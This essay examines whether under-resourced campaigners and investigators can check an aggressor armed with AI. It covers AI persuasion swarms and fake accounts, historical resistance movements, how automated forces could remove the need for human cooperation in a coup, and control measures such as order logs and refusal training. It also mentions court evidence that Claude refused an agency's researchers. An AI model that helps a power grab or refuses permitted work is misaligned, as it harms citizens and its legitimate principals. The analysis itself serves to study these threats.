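The compute would be affordable. If each of 10,000 fake citizens reads and writes a million tokens a day at $0.10 per million, the whole group costs $1,000 a day. The campaigner might be able to raise that much and run 10,000 agents of her own, but she would probably still be at a disadvantage. Schroeder and colleagues argue that outrage spreads further than careful argument, and that honest groups can't impersonate people or exploit their fears. If she used fake citizens and someone exposed them,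 she would also lose the credibility that her evidence about the register depends on.

Limiting fake accounts looks better than matching them. If every account has to belong to a real person, the ministry needs 10,000 people to lend their names, and any of them could refuse or talk to a reporter. The rule restores the need for human helpers that made earlier coups difficult.

Platforms have to enforce such a rule, but fake accounts inflate the user numbers they sell to advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want independent audits and financial penalties. They also want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging what is true. But a genuine protest can also produce thousands of similar messages in an evening, and a government could have them removed as fake.

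Proof of identity is even riskier when the aggressor runs the state. A government that issues identity documents can issue as many as it likes to people who don't exist. It can also use a proof-of-identity rule to identify its anonymous critics. Checks that prove an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one would protect those critics, but they wouldn't stop the government from inventing people.

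Fully independent swarms may still be rare. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that their components exist, but that nobody has proven they are widely deployed. It distinguishes them from invented personas that people direct by hand. An Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in 2026 seems to have used such personas. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets.

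That operation relied on the outlets' readers and reputations, so it didn't need its own audience. Stopping it would have taken little compute. Editors could have blocked all of the stories by insisting on a video call with each new contributor, which would have meant checking seven people.

### The 2026 midterms

Heavy spending on AI-generated political ads had no obvious result in the American midterm elections on November 3, 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on these ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Over 90% of it supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), but Democrats won by a landslide. In Michigan, the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed won after a Republican ad showed him hiding in a Trojan horse with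 a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM".

Nobody can tell from the results alone whether the ads swayed voters. Analysts and strategists concluded that they hadn't, and some thought many were too absurd to work. They may be right, but voters were unhappy with the Republicans, and the party might have lost by more without the ads. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $100 per vote, $187 million would have won about 1.9 million votes nationwide, which could easily go unnoticed in a landslide.

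The ads also tested something different from the experiments. AI made them cheaper to produce, but viewers watched them passively instead of conversing with an AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that did use AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. A randomized trial comparing voters who received those messages with voters who received none would provide much better evidence about AI persuasion than how the ads fared.

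Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience, as in 2016. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles, CNA reports. American intelligence agencies judged that foreign efforts had little effect overall. Some operations may still be undiscovered, and those that researchers find are probably the clumsier ones.

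### Whether compute can buy reach

If the ministry and the campaigner talk to the same voters, but the ministry's model took 1,000 times as much compute to train, the British estimate implies that it moves people by 15 points for every 10 that her model does. She can make up for that by reaching one and a half times as many people. If both sides use the same model but the ministry reaches ten times as many voters, it has ten times her effect. No improvement in her model could make up that difference, since she would need to move each person by 100 points instead of 10.

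A checker needs a reasonably good model and nearly as much reach as the aggressor. The checker doesn't need as much compute, as long as the aggressor can't turn compute into reach. That condition holds for television, paid ads and door-knocking, where the main expense is airtime and finding willing listeners.

It may not hold on platforms where anyone can open accounts and post for free. If readers see a random selection of posts about the register, and the ministry's agents write 99 of every 100, they will see the campaigner's side 1% of the time. Each side is seen in proportion to how much it posts, and the side with more compute can post more. Limits on accounts and on how often each one may post therefore help her more than extra compute would, because they prevent the ministry from getting more of its posts seen by spending more.

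Access to the best models could also matter because the companies that provide them control their use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same few companies for persuasive AI, those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A checker can avoid this dependence by using an open model, though each conversation would then be a few points less persuasive. But she still depends on the companies when voters ask their own assistants about the register, because the company that runs each assistant chooses its answers and already reaches those voters.

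## How dissidents and investigators checked better-equipped states

Before either side had AI, dissidents and investigators challenged states with more equipment, staff and reach. In the best-known cases, they exposed an abuse using stolen files, carbon paper or a bought list of phone calls, and someone with power then acted on the evidence. In other cases the evidence was just as good, but the government stayed in power.

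### A small office in Pennsylvania

In 1971 the FBI had wiretaps, informers, laboratories and thousands of agents. William Davidon, a physics professor, suspected that it was using them against the movement opposing the Vietnam War, but he couldn't prove it. He recruited seven other people, and they chose the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, because it had hardly any security. One of them visited beforehand, posing as a student researching jobs for women. On the night of March 8, while much of the country followed a boxing match between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier, they broke in and took more than 1,000 documents.

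The stolen FBI files revealed widespread surveillance of American citizens, as WHYY's *How to break into the FBI* recounts. One memo urged agents to interview more dissidents to make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The burglars sorted the papers by hand and mailed copies to newspapers, most of which refused at first to print anything. The Washington Post confirmed that the files were genuine and put the story on its front page. One document contained an unexplained word, COINTELPRO. NBC reporter Carl Stern had to sue the government to learn, almost three years after the burglary, that this was a secret program for disrupting political groups.

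The Senate's Church Committee, which exposed the program fully, began work in January 1975, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Activists Raid FBI Office in Media, PA*. A plaque in the town, reproduced in Historical Marker Database's *FBI Office Burglary*, credits the burglary with contributing to that investigation and so to congressional oversight of all federal intelligence agencies. The burglary was one of several causes, because by 1975 Congress was also reacting to Watergate and to newspaper reports of domestic spying by the CIA. The FBI never identified the burglars.

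### Carbon paper and hidden duplicators

The Soviet government controlled every legal printing press and broadcaster, and the KGB opened mail and tapped telephones. In April 1968 a group in Moscow began typing *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin that listed arrests, searches, trials and conditions in prison camps, with almost no commentary. Readers copied it themselves and passed it on, a practice known as samizdat, so the editors didn't need a press. If a typist makes six copies at a time and each reader does the same, the second round produces 36 copies and the third 216.

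The editors collected news through the same chain. They asked anyone with information to give it to the person who had handed them the bulletin, who would pass it on. They also warned readers not to trace the chain, because others would take them for informers.

The KGB stopped the *Chronicle* for a year and a half from late 1972 by arresting two prominent dissidents, who then informed on others, and by threatening more arrests for every new issue. In May 1974 Tatyana Velikanova, a mathematician, and two colleagues openly told foreign reporters that they were distributing it again. Western radio stations read its reports back to Soviet listeners, and Amnesty International published translations. Over 15 years the bulletin covered more than 400 political trials, none of which ended in acquittal. In 1980 a court sentenced Velikanova to four years in a prison camp and five in exile, and the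 last issue came out in 1983. The editors compiled a reliable record, but no Soviet court or parliament would act on it. Most political prisoners stayed in custody until Mikhail Gorbachev began releasing them in 1987.

Underground publishers in Poland were in a stronger position because an organized public supported them. Solidarity, an independent trade union, had about ten million members when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on December 13, 1981. The authorities cut telephone lines, interned thousands of activists and banned the union and its weekly newspaper. Printers who had escaped arrest used duplicators smuggled from the West and silk-screen frames they built at home. The largest underground weekly, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, had a print run of tens of thousands of copies. The CIA secretly paid for some of the equipment, so the printers had more resources than they appeared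 to have.

Much of what they printed was simple news, such as who was in prison and where workers had gone on strike, and readers acted on it. After waves of strikes in 1988, with the economy failing, Jaruzelski's government agreed to talks, and in June 1989 Solidarity won 99 of the 100 Senate seats. The underground press kept the movement together for seven and a half years, though Solidarity's success also depended on Moscow. Many Poles had feared a Soviet invasion in 1981, but by 1989 Gorbachev had made it clear that he wouldn't send troops.

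### Spyware and poison

Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can read everything on a phone and switch on the microphone. In 2016 NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 installation fee. That August, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He sent the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its researchers opened the link on their own phone and captured the spyware. With the security firm Lookout, they found that it relied on three flaws unknown to Apple, which fixed them within ten days.

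One wary target had therefore spoiled an expensive attack for all of NSO's customers. The researchers then searched for other customers by checking internet providers' domain name servers to see whether anyone had recently looked up websites that Pegasus used. By 2018 they had found suspected infections in 45 countries. The search took expertise and patience, but a few computers can send such queries.

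Companies and foreign governments responded more than NSO's customers did. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users, and the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company in November 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. The Emirati authorities arrested Mansoor in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. NSO developed attacks that need no click, so targets are less likely to notice something and ask for help.

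On August 20, 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight to Moscow. He was evacuated to Berlin, and a German military laboratory found that he had been poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent. Russia denied responsibility and opened no criminal case. Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public and leaked data, looked into the poisoning with The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN. In December they named members of a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that had followed Navalny for years. The investigators had bought phone records and passenger lists on a Russian black market, where officials and telephone company employees sell such data. Then they looked for people who had repeatedly flown to the same cities as Navalny at about the same time, a comparison that any laptop can do.

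Navalny also telephoned one of the officers, posing as an aide to a senior official. The officer talked for 49 minutes and explained how he had helped clean the poison off Navalny's underpants. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on FSB officers in August 2021. In Russia, police arrested Navalny as soon as he returned in January 2021 and detained thousands who protested. He died in an Arctic prison in February 2024.

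### Four movements that lost

On August 9, 2020, the election commission of Belarus announced that President Alexander Lukashenko had won 80% of the vote and his main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, 10%. The government cut off most of the internet for three days. Volunteers had built an online platform called Golos, which collected voters' photographs of their ballots and copies of official results sheets from about 1,300 polling stations. Tsikhanouskaya had roughly 470,000 votes on those sheets, or about 360 per station. The commission had given her about 589,000 nationwide, which left about 26 votes for each of the roughly 4,450 other stations. The sheets weren't a random sample, but no plausible difference between stations explains a gap that large.

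Up to 200,000 people marched in Minsk that month, and workers at some state factories went on strike. Western governments rejected the result and imposed sanctions. Russian President Vladimir Putin offered Lukashenko a $1.5 billion loan and a reserve police force. Police detained more than 30,000 people by the end of the year. Few officers defected, and Lukashenko remained president.

Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 faced police who had extensive camera networks and tools for unlocking seized phones. They hid their faces, organized through messaging apps and broadcast police violence live. The city's leader, Carrie Lam, withdrew the bill they had first opposed, which would have allowed extradition to mainland China. In November pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. In February 2020 a strike by hospital workers forced the government to close all but three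 border checkpoints with the mainland, as Erica Chenoweth recounts in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020).

On June 30, 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and police used it to arrest opposition politicians and newspaper editors. The journalist Bao Choy had used the public vehicle register to trace cars linked to a mob that attacked protesters and passengers at a train station. Police arrested her for giving a false reason for her search. Hong Kong's highest court cleared her in 2023, but her arrest had already shown other reporters that a routine records check could get them arrested.

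Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff stopped working, in one of the broadest refusals to cooperate in recent decades. The generals could block websites, unlock phones and bomb villages. The army killed more than a hundred people on a single day that March. Citizens filmed the killings, local monitors listed the dead by name, and investigators abroad worked out where the videos were filmed. Foreign governments imposed sanctions, and UN investigators collected evidence for future trials. Many opponents also took up arms and captured large areas, but the army kept the main cities. It dissolved the main opposition party, and its allied party won the elections it staged starting in December 2025.

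In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in Tehran after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Officials said her heart had failed. The reporter Niloofar Hamedi published a photograph of the family at the hospital, and protests spread to every province. The government could slow or cut mobile internet and track phones, but relatives of the dead contradicted official causes of death, and protesters sent videos abroad. In March 2024, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that physical violence by the authorities had led to Amini's death and that the state had committed crimes against humanity during the protests. By one count, security forces killed about 550 people. Hamedi spent more than a year in prison, and Iran's leaders stayed in power.

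In all four places, the most important facts were public within weeks, although the dissidents and investigators were far less well equipped than the state. More compute would have helped them document more votes and deaths, but the police and soldiers who kept the governments in power did not need that evidence, because many of them had seen the events themselves.

### How often movements succeed

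A handful of cases can't show how often resistance works. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to remove a national government or win territorial independence. Chenoweth and Stephan expanded it into a book of the same title in 2011, and Chenoweth updated the figures in a 2020 essay. A campaign generally counts as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

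| Campaigns | Nonviolent successes | Violent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900 to 2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

The definition excludes campaigns with smaller goals, such as restoring ten million names to an electoral register, so the table is little help in judging the campaigner's chances. She wants a ministry to obey the law and may never need to bring down the government.

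Chenoweth argues that unarmed movements succeed more often because they attract more people and more kinds of people, which gives them more ties to soldiers, officials and business owners who might change sides. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

Chenoweth considers whether the steep decline since 2010 is due to governments becoming more entrenched or better at responding. Peace Science Digest summarizes governments' improved methods as securing the loyalty of elites, infiltrating and dividing movements, and publicly claiming legitimacy. Chenoweth also considers whether the United States has stopped pressing its allies to respect human rights, but attributes the decline mostly to the movements themselves. Average peak turnout fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Movements rely more on street marches and less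 on strikes. Online organizing gathers crowds quickly, but it doesn't build the organization needed to plan or negotiate, and police can monitor it more easily. More than half of recent nonviolent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third.

Low turnout doesn't explain the failures in Belarus and Hong Kong. The largest marches in Minsk drew about 2% of Belarusians, and even the Hong Kong police counted 338,000 people at the peak of one march, about 4.5% of the city's population. Better repression may also partly explain smaller crowds elsewhere, because people who expect the police to identify them have a reason to stay home.

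Nonviolent campaigns also became more frequent as their success rate fell. Chenoweth counts 60 new campaigns from 2000 to 2009 and 96 in the following decade. Success rates of a little above 40% and a little below 34%, respectively, would mean about 25 and 32 successes. Other data are also consistent with an increase in attempts. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined 1.2 million protest events and found a break in the trend in autocracies and weak democracies during the Arab Spring.

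Chenoweth's research group, the Nonviolent Action Lab, later reported a much bleaker figure, with about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 ending in defeat. This figure covers a narrower set of movements than the table, but it may be the better guide for people resisting a power grab.

### The failures nobody recorded

The historical success rates of peaceful movements may be too high because failed ones are easy to miss. Historians record revolutions that topple governments, whatever their methods, and failed guerrilla wars leave bodies and news reports. A peaceful movement that the police break up in its first month may leave almost no record. One researcher who looked for missing South American campaigns found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

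Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such gaps matter by rerunning the book's eight main statistical models. The advantage of nonviolence wasn't statistically significant in three of them. He then took the most detailed model in which it was significant and added invented failures based on real ones. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to remove the significance. That model covered only 134 campaigns, partly because 28 failed nonviolent ones lacked complete data. It also held the number of participants constant, although nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting participants. Without that adjustment, the result withstood missing failures better but was vulnerable to other factors the model left out.

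Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluding that the book misreported some results in ways that favored civil resistance. They also find no clear basis in the data for claiming that civil resistance has a substantial advantage, but add that this isn't evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth's website has had an erratum and corrected tables since April 2026.

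The simple success rates are harder to overturn than the models' results. Nonviolent campaigns would have succeeded only as often as violent ones if historians had missed nearly one peaceful failure for every peaceful campaign they recorded. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a harsher version of this test, counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still didn't do better. But simple success rates can't rule out that people choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak.

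The average also hides differences between groups. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) reports that campaigns consisting only of excluded ethnic groups have succeeded less often than those consisting only of privileged groups, though the excluded groups still did better with nonviolent methods than violent ones. An aggressor who targets a minority may therefore face a weaker check than one who targets everyone.

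### What digital repression changed

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright compared dictatorships' digital repression with the protests they faced the following year, from 2001 to 2017. They measured repression using experts' ratings of how much each government censored, monitored or shut down social media and the internet. On average, a dictatorship had a 58% chance of facing at least one protest in a given year. When digital repression rose by slightly more than one standard deviation, that chance fell by about four to six percentage points, and the number of protests fell by roughly 6% to 10%.

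That effect is real, but most of the protests still happened. Torture and political killings also increased along with digital repression, probably because police can use surveillance to identify whom to arrest. In Egypt, hackers working for the government put spyware on dissidents' phones, and police arrested at least 33 opposition figures.

It is less clear that digital repression keeps dictators in power. Regimes that used more of it were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of about 3.8%. If digital repression caused this difference, it would cut a regime's chance of falling within ten years from about 32% to 22%. But when Frantz and colleagues followed individual regimes over time, they found no significant change in the risk as digital repression rose. The difference between regimes was also not statistically significant under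 other methods. Only 41 regimes fell in the years studied, too few to settle the question.

The data also predate language models that can read a whole country's messages for nine cents a person per year. In 2017 a government could collect more conversations than its officers could read, so the effect on protest may be larger now.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

The famous cases are a misleading sample for the same reason as the campaign data. People remember the Media burglars because they got away with it and the files they took caused a scandal. If nine other groups had broken into offices and found nothing, hardly anyone would write about them. Some successes also go unrecorded, since an official who drops an illegal plan for fear of a leak won't announce it. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common.

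The successes were also slow, as the table shows, and each state depended on people who could make mistakes or say no.

| Case | Time until somebody acted | People the state depended on |
|---|---|---|
| FBI files | Nearly four years to the Senate investigation | Agents who wrote candid memos and kept them in a poorly secured office |
| *Chronicle of Current Events* | No acquittals in 15 years | Guards, doctors and court staff who worked in view of prisoners and their relatives |
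| Solidarity's press | Seven and a half years from martial law to the election | Workers in state mines and shipyards |
| Pegasus | Ten days to Apple's fix, over five years to US export restrictions | Operators who had to trick a target into opening a link |
| Navalny | Eight months to sanctions on FSB officers, no prosecution in Russia | Officers who took flights and answered the phone, and clerks who sold data |

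AI could have sped up the reading, as it now does for reporters working through leaked documents, but it couldn't have shortened the wait for a Senate majority or a change of leadership in Moscow. An aggressor who can finish a takeover in weeks would gain far more from AI's speed than these dissidents and investigators could have.

Apple acted fastest and had the simplest reasons to act, since its customers were at risk and it could fix the flaws without anyone's permission.

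The governments in the four failures also depended on people, and enough of those people obeyed. In Myanmar hundreds of thousands of public employees refused to work, but most soldiers kept fighting. An aggressor with reliable AI systems could need fewer public employees and soldiers, which would leave fewer people to refuse orders or act as witnesses. Bellingcat could find the FSB team because its members had to travel with Navalny, and it could buy the passenger lists because a clerk was willing to sell them.

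## What turns exposure into restraint

Suppose a newspaper prints the ministry's order to remove opposition voters from the register. The ministry stops only if enough people believe the order is genuine, somebody with authority or leverage over the ministry intervenes, and the officials who run the register do as that person says.

Exposure can fail at any of these points. In Belarus the results sheets convinced Western governments, but nobody who could remove Lukashenko acted on them. In Australia a tribunal acted, but the government kept sending Robodebt notices for more than two and a half years. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, which may have moved its recordings to another company.

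Compute can help persuade people that a document is genuine. It does much less to make a judge rule or a clerk obey.

### Why rulers need other people

A president can't personally arrest a judge, run a power station or count the votes. Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers for force, officials for government and workers for the economy. Any of these people can refuse, for example by not signing a form, and refusing takes no compute.

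In March 1920, troops loyal to Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and the elected government fled. Officials wouldn't carry out his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

Refusing is still dangerous for a soldier, and one who expects to refuse alone will probably obey. Publishing a fact makes him more likely to refuse even if he already knew it, because he now knows that the others know it too.

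Forethought argues that AI workforces could end this dependence. A strike by officials achieves little if AI systems do their jobs, and even the people who helped a leader seize power would have no hold over him if he could later replace them. Forethought also argues that a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might lose its financial reason to keep everyone else prosperous. Governments that live off oil tend to answer less to their citizens than governments that live off taxes.

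### How much automation it takes

An aggressor doesn't need a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Suppose a leader needs a share m of the armed forces. AI systems that always obey him make up a share a, and a share q of the human soldiers refuse. He then commands

a + (1 − a)(1 − q)

of the force. Refusal stops him only if this is less than m, which means that

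q > (1 − m)/(1 − a)

Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the armed forces can be enough, so m is set at 10% here. A ruler needs a much larger share of the economy to keep working, and the table uses 70% of essential work as an illustrative figure.

| Share of the work that AI does | Soldiers who must refuse to stop a coup | Workers who must strike to stop a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 90% | Over 30% |
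| 5% | Over 95% | Over 32% |
| 10% | All of them isn't enough | Over 33% |
| 50% | All of them isn't enough | Over 60% |
| 70% | All of them isn't enough | All of them isn't enough |

So soldiers could lose their veto while strikes still work almost as well as before, and an army with one automated unit in ten would hardly look automated.

Headcount is a crude measure, though. Replacing a tenth of the force with machines is enough only if the other nine tenths stay in their barracks. If they fight, the machines have to beat them, but fighting demands much more of soldiers than refusing does. Some workers also matter far more than others, since a few hundred grid engineers can stop many factories.

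### Batteries, spare parts and chips

Somebody has to charge the drones, replace their rotors and repair the cooling in the data center. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It acknowledges that robots able to match people at every task will require significant technical progress. Until then, an army that has replaced its infantry still depends on its mechanics. The mechanics could stop it, but there are fewer of them than there were infantry, so a ruler can watch them more closely and pay them better.

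Foreign control of the chip supply is a weaker restraint on a usurper than it looks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, so foreign governments could cut off his supply. But the chips he already has would keep working for years. If his rivals doubled their compute every year while his stayed the same, his compute relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its starting level in three years. That would worry him if he feared invasion, but it would hardly help his own citizens, because reading their messages takes little compute, and that compute is getting cheaper. The threat of a cutoff is also weaker against a ruler of the United States, whose companies design most of these chips and own many of those in use.

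### Machines that refuse, and the records they keep

Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, as Forethought recommends. If this worked, an automated army might be harder to misuse than a human one, because every copy would refuse and none would obey out of fear of prison. Forethought also recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

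AI systems would have trouble deciding whom to obey when the law is unclear, as it would be if a president and a court gave contradictory orders. A leader could use AI to write legal arguments that persuade the systems to obey him. Military AI today follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal, and commanders may not want a machine to question their orders in a war. A single request often doesn't show whether the user means harm, since finding a security hole is also the first step in fixing it. Forethought therefore wants companies to log how people use their systems and look for suspicious patterns over many sessions, taking each user's job into account.

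Logs give checkers an advantage because software can record every order it receives, whereas a general can give an illegal order in a corridor and later deny it. A model that takes little compute to run could read all the recorded orders.

The log helps only if an outsider gets it. The version of Anthropic's Claude for national security agencies gives every prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. A parliament could require the army to send a court the hash of each day's log, so that nobody could secretly alter the log afterwards. The court still wouldn't learn about orders that the army never logged.

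### Days against months

The Spanish coup of 1981 collapsed within a day. But Apple took ten days to fix the flaws that Pegasus used, Microsoft took 50 days to cut off Unit 8200, and the Dutch court took almost two years to strike down SyRI. The last three responses would have come too late to stop a coup that succeeds over a weekend. The delay comes from notice periods, hearings and the time an official needs to work up the courage to act.

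South Korea had done the slow part, agreeing on a rule, in advance. Its constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demands it. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent troops to the parliament. Of its 300 members, 190 got into the chamber, some by climbing the fence, and at about 1 a.m. they voted unanimously to demand that he lift it. Yoon agreed to do so about six hours after his declaration.

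Nobody had to investigate anything that night, because Yoon had declared martial law on television and the National Assembly already had the constitutional power to overrule him. But the vote also depended on soldiers. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out and that he hadn't done it. Robots built to obey the president might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

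Other rules could work as quickly. One could require automated units to get fresh authorization every day from both the government and a body it doesn't control, and to stop if either authorization doesn't arrive. Delay usually helps the aggressor, but under this rule it would stop his automated units. Armies will object, with good reason, that an enemy could then stop their units by bombing a parliament or jamming a signal.

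An aggressor who has already won may repeal all of this. Forethought replies that many people who would seize power are opportunists who try only when they see an easy chance.

### A supplier that said no

Rulers depend on companies too, and in 2026 Anthropic found out how much a supplier can achieve by refusing. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

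The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws. The department's spokesman, according to WFMD, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. So the dispute was about who sets the limits, not about a plan that Anthropic had exposed.

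On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created to keep sabotage out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. Eight civilian agencies ordered an end to their use of its products, most of them within hours.

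Anthropic had little to back up its refusal. Its two limits existed only in the contract. It couldn't see what the department did with Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model it had already delivered. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. It could withhold its next model, but Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

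A supplier's refusal therefore works only if the other capable suppliers refuse too. If six companies can each supply a good enough model, and each has a 70% chance of refusing independently of the others, all six refuse only about 12% of the time. This conflicts with the advice to buy military AI from several companies. Having more suppliers makes a secret loyalty easier to notice, but it also helps a buyer get around any one company's refusal.

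### What the courts have said so far

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both on March 9 in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Her ruling came 27 days after Trump's order, which most of the agencies had carried out within hours. On August 27 she concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and granted a permanent injunction.

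The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation under the second statute, giving more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's losses (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent.

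Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Lin, by contrast, found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the refusals, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the one operation an Anthropic executive had questioned.

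On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban.

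Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could absorb the loss because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026)). A company that depended on defense contracts might have given in before any court ruled.

### Who gave the supplier a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said unelected executives shouldn't decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work. One of Hegseth's deputies said Anthropic had wanted the department to phone for permission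 whenever it needed an exception.

People who fear power grabs usually give this objection too little sympathy. Nobody elected Amodei, and Forethought lists the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A chief executive who could switch off an army's AI during a war could demand almost anything in return for leaving it on. Another company might use the same leverage to get tax breaks.

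It applies much less to what Anthropic could do. The company had no switch, and it offered to help the department move to another vendor. Declining to sell on certain terms leaves an elected government free to buy elsewhere. Lin agreed that the department may choose any vendor it likes, but she wouldn't allow it to punish a company for its criticism.

Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, have backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

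The appeals court's reasoning may apply to more than contract terms. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company has no control over a model after delivery. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought advises, would also constrain them, so the Pentagon could perhaps exclude its developer for that training. Forethought had also counted terms of service among the safeguards that a government can't remove on its own. Although Hegseth couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, he was able to exclude the company.

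Congress could settle much of this by putting the two limits into law. The limits would then bind every supplier, and elected politicians would have chosen them. But a legislature that the aggressor controls won't pass such a law, and suppliers that refuse to drop the limits matter most in that case.

### When exposure changes nothing

Once loyal machines are patrolling the capital, publishing their orders doesn't stop them. Somebody has to disable or defeat them, and the compute ratio matters again. Hacking is one of the tasks where extra compute keeps helping, so resisters with a thousandth of the aggressor's compute probably wouldn't find flaws in the machines before the aggressor fixed them. They would also need drones or soldiers, which no amount of compute can supply in a few days. But if hurried developers reused the same software in most military systems, one flaw could let resisters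 disable many machines. Defenders do much better if they look for flaws before anyone deploys the machines, while friendly governments and companies still have plenty of compute to lend them.

Exposure also fails when the aggressor hasn't broken a rule. Governments rarely use all their legal powers, because they don't have the staff. Suppose an AI system lets a tax office examine every business in the country, and the office fines only the rule-breakers whose owners give money to the opposition. Every fine is correct. The campaigner can compare how often the office fines each party's donors, but the comparison helps her in court only if the law requires equal enforcement.

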